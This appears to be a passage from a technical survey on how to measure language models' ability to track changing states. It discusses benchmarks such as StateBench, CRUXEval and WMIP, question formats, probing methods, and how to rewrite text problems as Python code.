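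All of them except the 275-million-parameter transformer did well on write-once problems. That model dropped to chance on inputs longer than those in its main training. On overwrite problems, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and every model lost some accuracy even at familiar lengths. On swaps, every model was at chance at every length. These figures overstate typical performance because they show each model's best result across six surface formats of the same problems.

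The researchers then gave the test to four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final state themselves. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems but fell to chance on self-updates and swaps once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench's median swap problem has 49 assignments in about 1,250 tokens, so that range corresponds very roughly to 400 to 2,500 assignments, a routine number for a program to execute.

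Petty and colleagues call these reasoning models, but they don't report how much written reasoning the models could use or whether they had tools. The models probably didn't have tools, since one that could run Python would need only a short script. The missing information about written reasoning matters more, because the amount allowed can change a score greatly. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol predicted program behaviour correctly in 74.8% of cases with its reasoning set to high and in 25.2% with reasoning at its minimum, without tools in either case. The StateBench result therefore shows that strong models fail on long chains of dependent updates in at least one realistic setting, but not whether they would still fail if they could use as many written steps as they needed.

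When accuracy falls, it is also unclear which part of the task the model got wrong. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Code World Model (CWM) on Python programs in which each line rearranges the values of five variables. CWM is a Meta model trained on recordings of running programs, and it can write out each line followed by the value of every variable. Both models became less accurate as programs got longer, and CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most of CWM's errors began when it copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made every later state wrong. It miscalculated updates far less often. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 lines.

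*LEAPS* (2026) also found a contrast between kinds of task. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall of stated facts stayed fairly steady while state tracking declined smoothly. A good score for finding facts in long documents is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow changes through them.

### Real programs as a test of variable tracking

StateBench's programs are artificial, and an obvious alternative is to show a model ordinary code and ask what it returns. The best-known test of this kind is CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They had the Code Llama model write about 102,000 functions, ran them to get the correct outputs, and kept only short ones that a good programmer could work through mentally in about a minute. One of the functions contains a loop that lengthens a list. For the input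 [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], the loop amounts to four steps:

```python
nums.append(nums[-4])
nums.append(nums[-3])
nums.append(nums[-2])
nums.append(nums[-1])
```

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so `nums[-1]` is the last item. Each step adds a number to the end, which changes the items that negative positions refer to. The correct result is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is what the function would return if it read all four numbers from the original list. This error is the code equivalent of repeating the starting description of a box.

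In 2024, GPT-4 got 63.4% of the benchmark's outputs right when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote out its steps. CWM has since reached 94.0% with written reasoning (*CWM*, 2025), so the benchmark has little room left to separate strong models.

A CRUXEval score also depends on skills other than state tracking. When Rahmani examined CWM's errors, text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the failures. He then gave the model chains of five nested functions. It got every one right for numbers, lists, single characters and four other kinds of data, but only 25% right for strings, even though it could reliably apply each string function on its own. Rahmani blames the way models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is one token by itself, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so the model fails to find it. A wrong answer in CRUXEval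 may therefore reflect trouble with spelling more than trouble with tracking state.

The kind of update also varies between functions. Petty and colleagues measured the sensitivity of CRUXEval's programs and found peaks at both extremes, where either nearly every step affects the output or almost none does. Averaging over both groups of functions has the same drawback as averaging over boxes that changed and boxes that didn't.

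Newer tests cover the middle of a program's run as well as the end. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, REval, which includes questions about a variable's value during execution and lowers a model's score if it gets a later question right after missing an earlier one. This guards against correct answers that don't come from following the program.

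*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* applies the idea to 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each program has one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one. The model must predict the final output of both runs, and the values of several variables during and just after a loop in the longer run. In one case, the loop runs 1,002 times and the model must give the values of three variables after 501 iterations. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning and no tools, predicted the final output correctly for 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the longer ones, but answered only 65.5% of the questions about the middle of the loop and 63.5% of those about its end correctly.

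These drops can't be attributed to tracking alone, because a longer run can also involve larger numbers and different branches, and the state questions require several values in an exact format. The researchers also checked whether errors increased with the total amount of data a program held over its run, and found no evidence of this after adjusting for the task, the model and similar factors. The kind of update a program makes may matter more than how much the model has to remember, but this experiment didn't vary the kind of update directly.

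Tests like these work only if the model can't run the program. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, note that a coding agent can obtain any output or intermediate value with a few tool calls and no understanding of the code. They instead give the agent a program with missing pieces to fill in so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed result. Even with every tool available, the best of five recent models solved 54% of the large puzzles. The task tests reasoning about programs in general, so it is a poor measure of state tracking alone.

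### Comparing the benchmarks

Two older English-language benchmarks also come up often in work on state tracking. bAbI, which researchers at Facebook published in 2015, contains very simple artificial stories about people walking between rooms and carrying objects. ProPara, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis and asks where each ingredient is after each sentence. Its questions often depend on general knowledge, which doesn't help with a carefully designed box problem.

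| Benchmark | What changes | Length | What a score tells you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Objects go into, out of and between boxes, mostly by overwriting a location | 12 operations, with fewer than four per box on average | Whether a model can give the complete contents of a box, if accuracy is split by relevant operations |
| bAbI | The locations of people and the things they carry | Short stories, in which often only one to three sentences matter | Whether a model can follow very simple events; a high score says little about longer or less formulaic texts |
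| ProPara | The location and existence of ingredients in a natural process | One paragraph | Tracking together with reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| StateBench | Variables, with a separate score for each of four kinds of update | 8 to 64,000 assignments | Which kind of update a model fails on, and at what length |
| CRUXEval | Variables in short Python functions, many of them strings | 3 to 13 lines of code | Whether a model can execute a short program, including its knowledge of Python's string functions |
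| Output and checkpoint questions on real programs | Several variables at once, in the middle of a run and at its end | Up to loops of a thousand or more steps | Whether a model can follow a long run, with effects of arithmetic and answer format mixed in |

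## Choosing how to question the model

A model's score depends heavily on how the tester asks the question, even when the problems are well designed. Tang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on box problems with one relevant operation. It got 28.8% right when it had to complete sentences such as "Box 1 contains the", 75.2% with an instruction in the prompt, and 91.3% with two solved examples. Some of this difference has nothing to do with tracking. A sentence ending in "contains the" has no natural continuation if the box is empty, and Tang and colleagues traced many of CodeLlama 13B's errors to this. When they left out the empty boxes, its accuracy with one relevant operation rose from 5.1% to 12.6%.

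A tester can ask for only the answer, let the model write out its working, compare the probabilities it gives to a set of candidate answers, or examine its internal activations instead of its answers. A model that fails under one of these methods may do well under another.

### Bare answers

A model that has to answer immediately must do all its tracking inside its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. WMIP, the benchmark by Hou and colleagues, tests this. Its generator gives three people starting scores between 5 and 20, lists gains, losses and transfers of points, and asks for one person's final score. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, which leaves 12. The prompt asks for only the final number, and the model can produce at most 16 tokens. The generator discards any problem in which the person's final score equals their starting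 score, so copying the starting score never works.

Every transfer has a stated amount, so Leo's final score is a plain sum (15 + 2 − 2 − 3). StateBench calls these self-updates. The prompt includes a warning that the model can't refer back to the starting scores, although they remain in the text. The hard part is picking out the right numbers and combining them without writing anything down.

The 18 models solved 84.9% of problems with a single arithmetic step but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. Accuracy was 44.4% with three updates and 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more updates, no model solved more than two problems in 20. Even GPT-5.2, which solved 56 of the 60 shorter problems, solved only 21 of the 140 with 10 to 100 updates. At 100 updates, 326 of the 360 responses contained exactly one number and it was wrong, so most of the failures were real errors.

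Hou and colleagues also used two other kinds of question. In one, they asked for a person's score partway through the list, after the first, second or third change to it. Accuracy fell from 53.3% after the first change to 30.0% after the third. If models had some shortcut to the final state, questions about the score after the third change should have been the easiest.

The other kind asked for the scores of one, two or four people at once. In the control problems, the same updates applied to people the question didn't ask about, so the correct answers were the starting scores. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 control problems right but only 4 of 60 when the scores had changed. This is good evidence of a tracking failure, because the instructions and the answer format were the same. The averages over all the models are harder to interpret. Models got only 38% to 52% of the control problems right,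 mostly because several ran out of tokens before finishing.

A low token limit can make a strong model score badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the shorter problems, while a Granite model with only 350 million parameters scored 5. All of Sonnet's responses had hit the limit. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens, kept the same prompt and scored the last number in each response, Sonnet got all 60 right. Its responses contained other numbers before the answer, so it was probably working the problems out in writing despite the instruction. Across all 18 models, this change raised accuracy from 31.7% to 50.9%, about a third of the way to the 88.0% they reached when the prompt asked for written steps.

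Wording also affected scores. On another set of 30 problems with the 16-token limit, Sonnet scored zero with the original wording and 27 with a more casual one. Any report of a low score for bare answers should therefore include the share of responses that the limit cut off.

Such scores matter partly because they might predict how well models use software tools. Hou and colleagues checked this against the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which rates models on that skill, using a rank correlation (1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated). WMIP's core score had a correlation of 0.449 with the leaderboard's overall score, compared with 0.716 for single-step arithmetic. The difference could be due to chance, and it vanished when they left out the four models with the most cut-off responses. Better models tend to be better at both tracking and tool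 use, but the data don't show that tracking predicts tool use any better than single-step arithmetic does.

### Written steps

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured how much writing helps on three small tasks. In LinearWorld, three people in a line swap places, and the question is whether one is to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, three people hold an apple, a banana or nothing, and swap what they hold. In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. Each problem has between zero and ten updates.

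The table shows Llama 3 70B's accuracy on two of the tasks. Each figure is based on 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Number of updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandSwap, no request for steps | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| HandSwap, written steps | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| Lights, no request for steps | 100% | 96% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
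| Lights, written steps | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The model answered perfectly when nothing changed, so it understood both tasks. Without written steps, its accuracy on HandSwap fell to about chance for three options. Its accuracy fell less on Lights, probably because pressing a switch overwrites a light's earlier state, whereas a swap doesn't erase anything.

Asking for written steps doesn't guarantee useful ones. Mixtral, another open model, improved from 41% to 78% on Lights with ten updates, but on HandSwap it fell from 42% to 38%. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the solved example for Lights goes through the switch presses one by one, whereas the one for HandSwap only lists who holds what at the end. A model that imitates the HandSwap example writes a sentence but doesn't record any intermediate state.

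The opposite problem is a model that writes out steps without being asked. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on all three tasks without a request for steps, but this is weak evidence of tracking without writing, because it was apparently writing out its reasoning anyway. Rezaee and colleagues found that its responses grew longer with the number of updates almost as consistently without the request (a correlation of 0.85) as with it (0.91). For Llama 3 8B without the request, the correlation was 0.01. GPT-4o's scores with and without the request therefore measure much the same thing. Limiting the length of the answer, as WMIP does, would have separated the two conditions.

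Models can do much better when they write out each step than when they answer directly. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models and checkpoints with up to 14 billion parameters on a simplified box problem. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and between 2 and 24 swaps rearrange them. With 24 possible arrangements, a guess is right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B got essentially every problem right when it wrote the arrangement after each swap. When it had to answer directly, it did no better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. The other models that could do the task in writing also did no better than guessing, averaging 4.1%. The larger models had some success answering directly only with two swaps, where Qwen3-14B reached 58%.

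When the model writes out each step, it needs only the last arrangement and the next swap, so it never has to combine many swaps in one pass. The test then measures whether the model can repeatedly apply a single swap and copy the rest of the state without mistakes.

Small error rates add up quickly in such a chain. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake finishes 24 steps correctly in about 79% of cases (0.99²⁴). Google's Gemma 3 4B got 30% of Xin's 24-swap problems right in writing, which corresponds, on the same assumptions, to about 95% accuracy per step. Accuracy by number of steps is therefore more informative than one overall figure here too.

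A correct trace still leaves open whether the model used it. It could have worked out the answer internally and written plausible steps alongside. Xin tested this by changing one of the model's own steps and letting it continue. Suppose that the boxes start as A B C D and the swaps are 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 1 with 3:

| Step | True arrangement | With an edit after the second swap |
|---|---|---|
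| Swap 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap 3 and 4 | B A D C | **C A D B** |
| Swap 1 and 3 | D A B C | D A C B |

A model that relies on its written steps answers D A C B, which is wrong but follows from the edited line. A model that tracks the boxes some other way could still answer D A B C.

The Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the edit in 16% to 18% of cases, and those with 14 billion did so in 97% to 100%. Some of this difference arises because small models can't apply the remaining swaps reliably. But when Xin counted only problems in which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, the smallest models still followed it in just 39% to 44% of cases. Models returned to the true arrangement in at most 6% of cases.

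For the larger models, the written arrangements determined the answer. Xin acknowledges that a model could follow an edited arrangement and still be tracking the state internally. But the same models were guessing without their written steps, so there is little sign that they had anything else to rely on. This may not hold for stronger models or shorter problems, since a model that can already do two swaps internally has less need of written steps. The experiment also left out models trained to produce long reasoning.

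For models that act over many turns, another question is when they write. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two Qwen models a small file system in which some files were locked. Each model had to archive the unlocked log files without touching any locked file. Every so often, a background process flipped one file's lock and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The history contained everything needed to work this out.

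When Qwen3-8B issued commands directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When it reasoned in writing before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not Mouseli and Moayedi deleted its earlier reasoning from the prompt. So the benefit came mostly from working out the state again before each command.

Old notes could even do harm. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a flip locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when the note was still in the prompt and in 10 when it wasn't. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the model an accurate table of every lock, with no reasoning, but this didn't reproduce the benefit of its own reasoning. A model can be given the correct state and still take the wrong action, so a test that only asks for the state can't show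 that an agent will act on it.

### Free answers and probabilities

All of these tests require the model to understand a question and answer in the expected form. A small model that has only learned to continue text may fail at that even if it can follow the story. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore used two ways of asking and tried both on people as well as models.

The stories have five levels of complexity. At the simplest, someone puts one object in one place. The fourth level has three objects moving among three places, and the fifth has four objects and four places. A fourth-level story goes roughly like this: Anna puts a postcard in the box, moves a scarf from the basket to the drawer, then finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the box. The question is where the postcard is.

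The 48 human participants read stories from the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond, either by naming the place or by choosing between two options. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth when they named the place, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose. For each task, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50%, so these averages are probably a little high. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level, so the stories are too easy to separate strong models.

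For models, the equivalent of choosing is to compare probabilities. The tester writes two possible continuations of a story. In one, Emma later takes her wallet out of the box, where she left it, and in the other she takes it out of the bag, where it was before. The model doesn't have to answer anything. The tester adds up the log-probabilities that it gives to the tokens of each ending,

score(ending) = Σ log p(token | story and earlier tokens of the ending),

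and counts the model as correct if the true ending has the higher score. A coin flip would be right half the time.

On this measure, the Pythia models improved with size, from just over 50% to nearly 90%. But when asked to name the place in a single word, base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) did no better than chance. A tester who used only free answers would have concluded that these models couldn't follow even a short story.

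In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, raised accuracy on free answers by up to 52.4 percentage points but didn't improve the probability scores. The smallest model's probability score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that tuning helps models express an ability they already have.

That is plausible, but the probability test is also less demanding, so base models may have had only part of the ability that free answers require. Wording can also affect the comparison. In the published examples for the two simplest levels, the false ending names more places that don't appear in the story than the true ending does, so a model that merely favours words it has already seen would tend to choose correctly. The examples for the harder levels don't have this imbalance, but checking for such preferences still seems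 wise, because untrained models scored 42% on BabyLM's multiple-choice box questions for similar reasons.

Probability scores are a good way to test whether a small or untuned model has picked up anything about a changing situation, but they are a poor basis for claims about what users would get from the model, since users read its written answers.

### Looking inside the model

No pattern of correct answers can show whether a model updates a running record as it reads or works out the state only when asked. Tang and colleagues used probes to look for such a record in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their prompts end with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the". In a shortened version of the example that ends this way, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. A watch then goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and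 the apple moves to Box 1.

The probes read the activations at the final "the", just before the model names an object. If the model had kept a full record while reading, the activations there could contain the location of every object. If it had only gathered what the question needs, they would contain the contents of Box 1 and little else. Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each possibility, with one probe for each of the 100 objects in their data:

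| | Global probes | Local probes |
|---|---|---|
| What each probe must tell | Which box the object is in, if any | Whether the object is in the box in the question |
| Correct output for the example | Apple, peach and watch in Box 1, clock in Box 2, jar in none | Yes for apple, peach and watch, no for clock and jar |
| Accuracy for CodeLlama 13B | Below 30% | Nearly 90% |
| Accuracy from guessing | About 12% | About 50% |

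The accuracy figures cover only objects mentioned in the text. Without that restriction, a probe could score well by answering "not here" for the 90 or so objects that never appear. A third set of probes, which only had to tell whether the text mentioned an object, did well. So the activations reflected the whole text but didn't group the objects by box.

Tang and colleagues also placed probes at the box number in each operation, to test whether the model had updated that box's contents by then. For CodeLlama 13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Their accuracy was still 88%, because most objects are not in any given box, so a probe that usually predicts that an object is absent is usually right. Probes at the end of the question had almost the same accuracy, 89%, but they found 63% of the objects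 in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct.

They also checked whether the model applied the operations in order, from lower layers to higher ones. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. Instead, both were readable in about the same layers, as if the model combined the relevant operations all at once.

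These results make a running record unlikely for this kind of prompt, though they can't rule one out. The probes were linear, so they could only use weighted sums of the activations, and a model might store a record in a more complicated form. The question also came at the end of every prompt, so these experiments don't test whether a model that sees the question first could follow the relevant box from the start.

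A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, so it treats probe accuracy as evidence of correlation only.

Tang and colleagues found that in a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could tell from the activations at both "jar" and "2" that the jar was gone, and they were more accurate at "2". They then erased this information from the activations at one word at a time. When they erased it at "jar" in the early layers, the model went back to listing the jar. Erasing it at "2" had no effect, so the model wasn't using the information at the word where the probes were more accurate.

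Probes have also been informative when the model answers wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures how often a probe recovers the correct item in these cases. A result above chance means that the activations still carry information about the right answer, but it doesn't show why the model gave a wrong one.

A probe can also do the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, set out to recover the complete course of events in bAbI stories, with every object's location after every sentence. This is demanding, because if Mary picks up a football and walks to the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen too, though no sentence mentions it there. Liu's decoder took Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence and estimated where each person was and who held each object. It then applied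 a fixed rule:

- If someone holds the object, it is wherever that person is.
- If nobody holds it, it stays where it was after the previous sentence.

The version of the decoder that combined this rule with a memory of earlier movements of people and objects got 98.1% of the locations right, and the entire story right in 82.8% of cases. Liu then replaced the activations with the raw vectors for the words of the current sentence, from before any layer had processed them. These vectors contain nothing about earlier sentences, yet the decoder scored 98.5%. The decoder was doing the tracking itself, using only what each sentence described, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model had an accurate picture of the story.

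Simpler decoders are less prone to this, but they did far worse. A linear probe that predicted object locations directly from the activations got 42.0% right, and the decoder with the fixed rule but without the memory got 46.2%. These low scores don't prove that the information is missing either. The control with raw word vectors makes the result interpretable, and any probing study of state tracking should include one. Li and colleagues' probes of T5 and BART had a related weakness, since they could score well on beakers that hadn't changed.

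### Matching the question to the claim

The question format should give the model exactly as much freedom as the claim being tested does. Testing whether a model can track state without writing out intermediate steps requires a format that prevents it from writing them. If the claim is about what the model can do for a user, the format should allow those steps. The table applies this rule to the most common claims.

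| Claim | How to ask | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can track a state without writing anything | Bare answers with a tight token limit | The share of cut-off responses, and the same questions with nothing changed |
| The model can solve state-tracking problems | Written steps with plenty of room | Accuracy by number of operations, and whether the steps record the state |
| The model's answer depends on its written steps | Edit one step and let the model continue | Only cases in which the steps were correct before the edit |
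| A small or untuned model has learned something about changing situations | Compare the probabilities of a true and a false ending | That the endings are equally long and use equally familiar words |
| The model keeps a running record as it reads | Probes for every entity at several points in the text | A control on raw word vectors, and whether erasing the information changes the answer |
| An agent will act correctly when things change | Let it act | Wrong actions after a change, especially when old notes are still in the prompt |

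Comparisons between models or prompts need to use the same questioning method on both sides. This matters particularly when comparing plain text with code. If a model answers a prose question with only a number but writes out the variables when given a program, the difference in accuracy may come mostly from the written steps rather than the notation.

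## Rewriting a problem as code

Comparing code with plain text requires writing the same problem in both forms. If a program generated the problem, as with the boxes, it can print both versions from its own record, so they will match. Ordinary prose has no such record, so a person or, more often, a model has to translate it, and a mistake in the translation can change the answer before any tracking begins.

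### From a story to a program

The published methods differ in detail but mostly share these steps:

1. Name a variable for each entity whose state matters.
2. Write the initial state by giving each variable its starting value, or `None` if the text doesn't give one.
3. Turn each sentence into code. A plain event becomes an assignment, a conditional sentence becomes an "if" block, and a kind of event that keeps recurring can become a function.
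4. Keep the original sentence above its code as a comment, a line that starts with `#` and that Python ignores.
5. End with the question.

Here is a short story after translation:

```python
# A jar holds four coins and a tin is empty.
jar = 4
tin = 0

# Ben drops three more coins into the jar.
jar = jar + 3

# If the jar holds more than ten coins, he moves five of them to the tin.
if jar > 10:
    jar = jar - 5
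    tin = tin + 5

# He spends two coins from the jar.
jar = jar - 2

# Question: how many coins are in the jar?
```

The jar goes from 4 coins to 7. The "if" block doesn't run, because 7 is not more than 10, and spending two coins leaves 5. A model that reads this program still has to work this out, because the running total of 7 isn't written in it. The translator has done only smaller jobs, such as settling that "them" means coins from the jar and spelling out that a move changes both containers. Writing `jar = 7` for the second sentence would also be correct, but it would do part of the tracking for the model, as the Python version of the box problem did with the book.

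Two common mistakes change the answer in different ways:

| Translation | What differs | Coins in the jar after each sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 4, 7, 7, 5 | 5 |
| Missed condition | The "if" line is absent, so the two lines under it always apply | 4, 7, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Wrong initial value | The program starts with `jar = 0` | 0, 3, 3, 1 | 1 |

Both faulty programs are valid Python and look reasonable. The wrong starting value affects the final answer because every later line builds on the old total. If Ben had emptied the jar halfway through, the mistake would not have mattered. A missed condition also makes no difference when the condition is true. For example, if the jar had started with eight coins, the program would give 4 with or without the "if". A correct final answer therefore doesn't prove that the translation was correct, so anyone who uses model-written code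 prompts should read a sample of them.

### Writing the states as code

An early use of this idea had the model write its answer as code. Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) observed in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* that tables and graphs look unnatural when flattened into text, but that Python has ordinary ways to write them. Their method, CoCoGen, therefore has a code-trained model complete a partly written program.

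One of their three tasks was ProPara, the collection of paragraphs about natural processes. Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, had paid online workers write 488 paragraphs about 183 processes. Annotators then recorded where each ingredient was before the process and after every sentence, which came to 81,345 annotations. A paragraph with m sentences and n ingredients gives a grid of (m + 1) × n states. CoCoGen turns each row of the grid into a Python function. For the start of photosynthesis, with simplified names, the program looks like this:

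```python
def before_the_process():
    water = "soil"
    light = "sun"
    co2 = None

def roots_absorb_water():
    water = "roots"
    light = "sun"
    co2 = "UNK"

def water_reaches_leaf():
    water = "leaf"
    light = "sun"
    co2 = "UNK"
```

`None` means that an ingredient doesn't exist, and "UNK" means that its location is unknown. Each function covers one sentence and lists every state after it, including those that didn't change. The program is only a layout for the answer. Running it would have no effect, because nothing calls the functions and their variables disappear when a function ends. The prompt contained three solved examples and the opening of a new program. The model wrote the remaining functions, so it had to track the states itself.

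The published example also shows how easy it is to get an initial value wrong. It initializes carbon dioxide to `None`, although the gas exists before the roots absorb anything. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues mark its starting location as unknown in their grid for photosynthesis.

Madaan and colleagues compared Codex, then OpenAI's main model for code, with two GPT-3 models that received text prompts. Precision is the share of a model's answers that are correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

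| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, code prompt | 80.0 | 53.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3 (davinci), text prompt | 75.5 | 47.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3 (curie), text prompt | 95.1 | 22.3 | 36.1 |

Curie's recall was low largely because its answers were in the wrong format, so these scores partly measure whether a model can fill in a grid at all. The gap between Codex and davinci is 5.0 points, averaged over five choices of examples. The notation or the model could explain the gap, since the researchers changed both.

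They did separate the two on other tasks, though not on ProPara. In ProScript, a model gets the steps of an everyday plan, such as serving pies, and works out which steps depend on which. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 |

Code prompts helped both models, and Codex about twice as much as davinci, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the paper's main results, davinci scored 48.9 with a text prompt on the same task, almost as high as its 49.3 with code, perhaps because the text prompts had different layouts. Puerto and colleagues also point out that this version of davinci had seen some code in training, so it was not a pure text model. Codex scored 52.0 with one Python layout and 56.5 with another, a difference nearly as large as the whole gap on ProPara. And a plan's dependencies don't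 change over time, so even a clear result on ProScript would only suggest what happened on ProPara.

### Leaving the rules to functions

CoCoGen's functions only list values, but a function can also contain the rule for how a state changes, which leaves the model less to work out. *CORRPUS* (Dong, Martin and Callison-Burch, 2022) compared three ways of dividing this work between the code and the model. Its prompts define one type of variable for characters, with a name, a location and an inventory, and another for objects. Given one solved example, Codex writes the code for a new story.

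In one story, Mary goes to the bathroom and picks up a football, John goes to the kitchen, and Mary goes back to the garden. The football is now in the garden too. The table shows what Codex has to do with the last sentence under each style, and its accuracy on this kind of question, which comes from the second task of bAbI:

| Prompt style | What the prompt provides | What Codex writes for the last sentence | Accuracy |
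|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | The sentences as comments | New locations for Mary and the football | 67.0% |
| Specific functions | An empty function named after each sentence | The same new locations, inside that function | 78.7% |
| Abstract functions | Finished functions such as `go` and `pick_up` | A call to `go` with Mary and the garden | 99.1% |

With a plain-text prompt, Codex got 57.8% right and GPT-3 got 56.5%, where guessing gets 25%, so training on code made little difference until the format changed as well. The code styles also had Codex write more before it answered, with something for every sentence. GPT-3 did worse when it wrote out its reasoning in prose (46.4%), but Dong and colleagues didn't try that prompt with Codex. The gain of about nine points from comments alone could therefore come from the notation or from writing a line of working for each event.

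The 99.1% result warrants more caution because the researchers had already written the rule that the football goes where Mary goes, as a loop in the function `go` that moves everything a character is carrying. Codex only had to match each sentence to a function and fill in the names. The finished program ends by printing the answer, but it is unclear from the paper whether Python ran the program or Codex supplied the printed value. If Python ran it, Python did the tracking, not Codex. An earlier system executed hand-written functions of this kind and scored 100% on the same task. The paper's example would fail if run as printed, because it defines `pick_up` but calls `pickup`.

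The researchers also tried to find contradictions in longer stories, using a dataset from the story-writing system Re³. It has 50 groups, each with two conflicting premises and a story written from each. The task is to identify which premise-story pairs are consistent and which are contradictory. Codex recorded each character's appearance, age, occupation and relations as code. GPT-3 turned the code back into sentences, and a smaller model compared them with the premise. For example, the system flagged a contradiction if the premise gave Joan blue eyes and the story gave her brown ones.

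The score for this task is the chance that the system rates a clashing pair as more contradictory than a matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Specific functions scored 0.794, comments only 0.751 and abstract functions 0.704. The best earlier method, which had GPT-3 extract the same kind of information as text, scored 0.684. Abstract functions did best on bAbI and worst here, probably because a character's eye colour needs no update rule and the ready-made functions only add clutter. Eye colour isn't supposed to change, so this task tests binding more than tracking. All the results come from single runs, and with 50 groups of stories the order of the three styles could easily be due to chance.

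### Translating first, then answering

In CoCoGen and CoRRPUS, the model writes the answer as part of the program. The code prompting of Puerto and colleagues keeps translation and answering apart, in two prompts to the same model. Three to five solved translations guide the first step, and the model reasons step by step in the second. The code uses mostly true-or-false variables and lists of strings, has "if" blocks but no loops or functions, and doesn't have to run. A rule about who may handle a dead person's estate becomes something like this:

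```python
# You can apply if you are 18 or over and the closest living relative.
if age >= 18 and closest_relative:
    can_apply = True
```

The variable that answers the question starts as `None`, with a comment that marks it as the one to find.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and two open models, Mixtral and the smaller Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. BoardgameQA has three versions, numbered by how many steps of reasoning a question needs. Each figure below is the F1 score with code prompts minus the score with text prompts, on the test questions:

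| Model | ConditionalQA | ShARC | BoardgameQA-1 | BoardgameQA-2 | BoardgameQA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.90 | −7.97 | +7.52 | +18.14 | +22.52 |
| Mixtral | −3.44 | +5.29 | −3.05 | +7.75 | +14.57 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.46 | +6.32 | +6.40 | +2.49 | +0.93 |

Code prompts scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by an average of 8.53 points. In the other four they lost an average of 4.23 points, so the average gain over all 15 was about 5.1. Three of the 11 gains account for more than half of the total gain. The paper's abstract gives the largest gains for Mixtral and Mistral as 7.75 and 16.78, but its results table gives 14.57 and 6.40.

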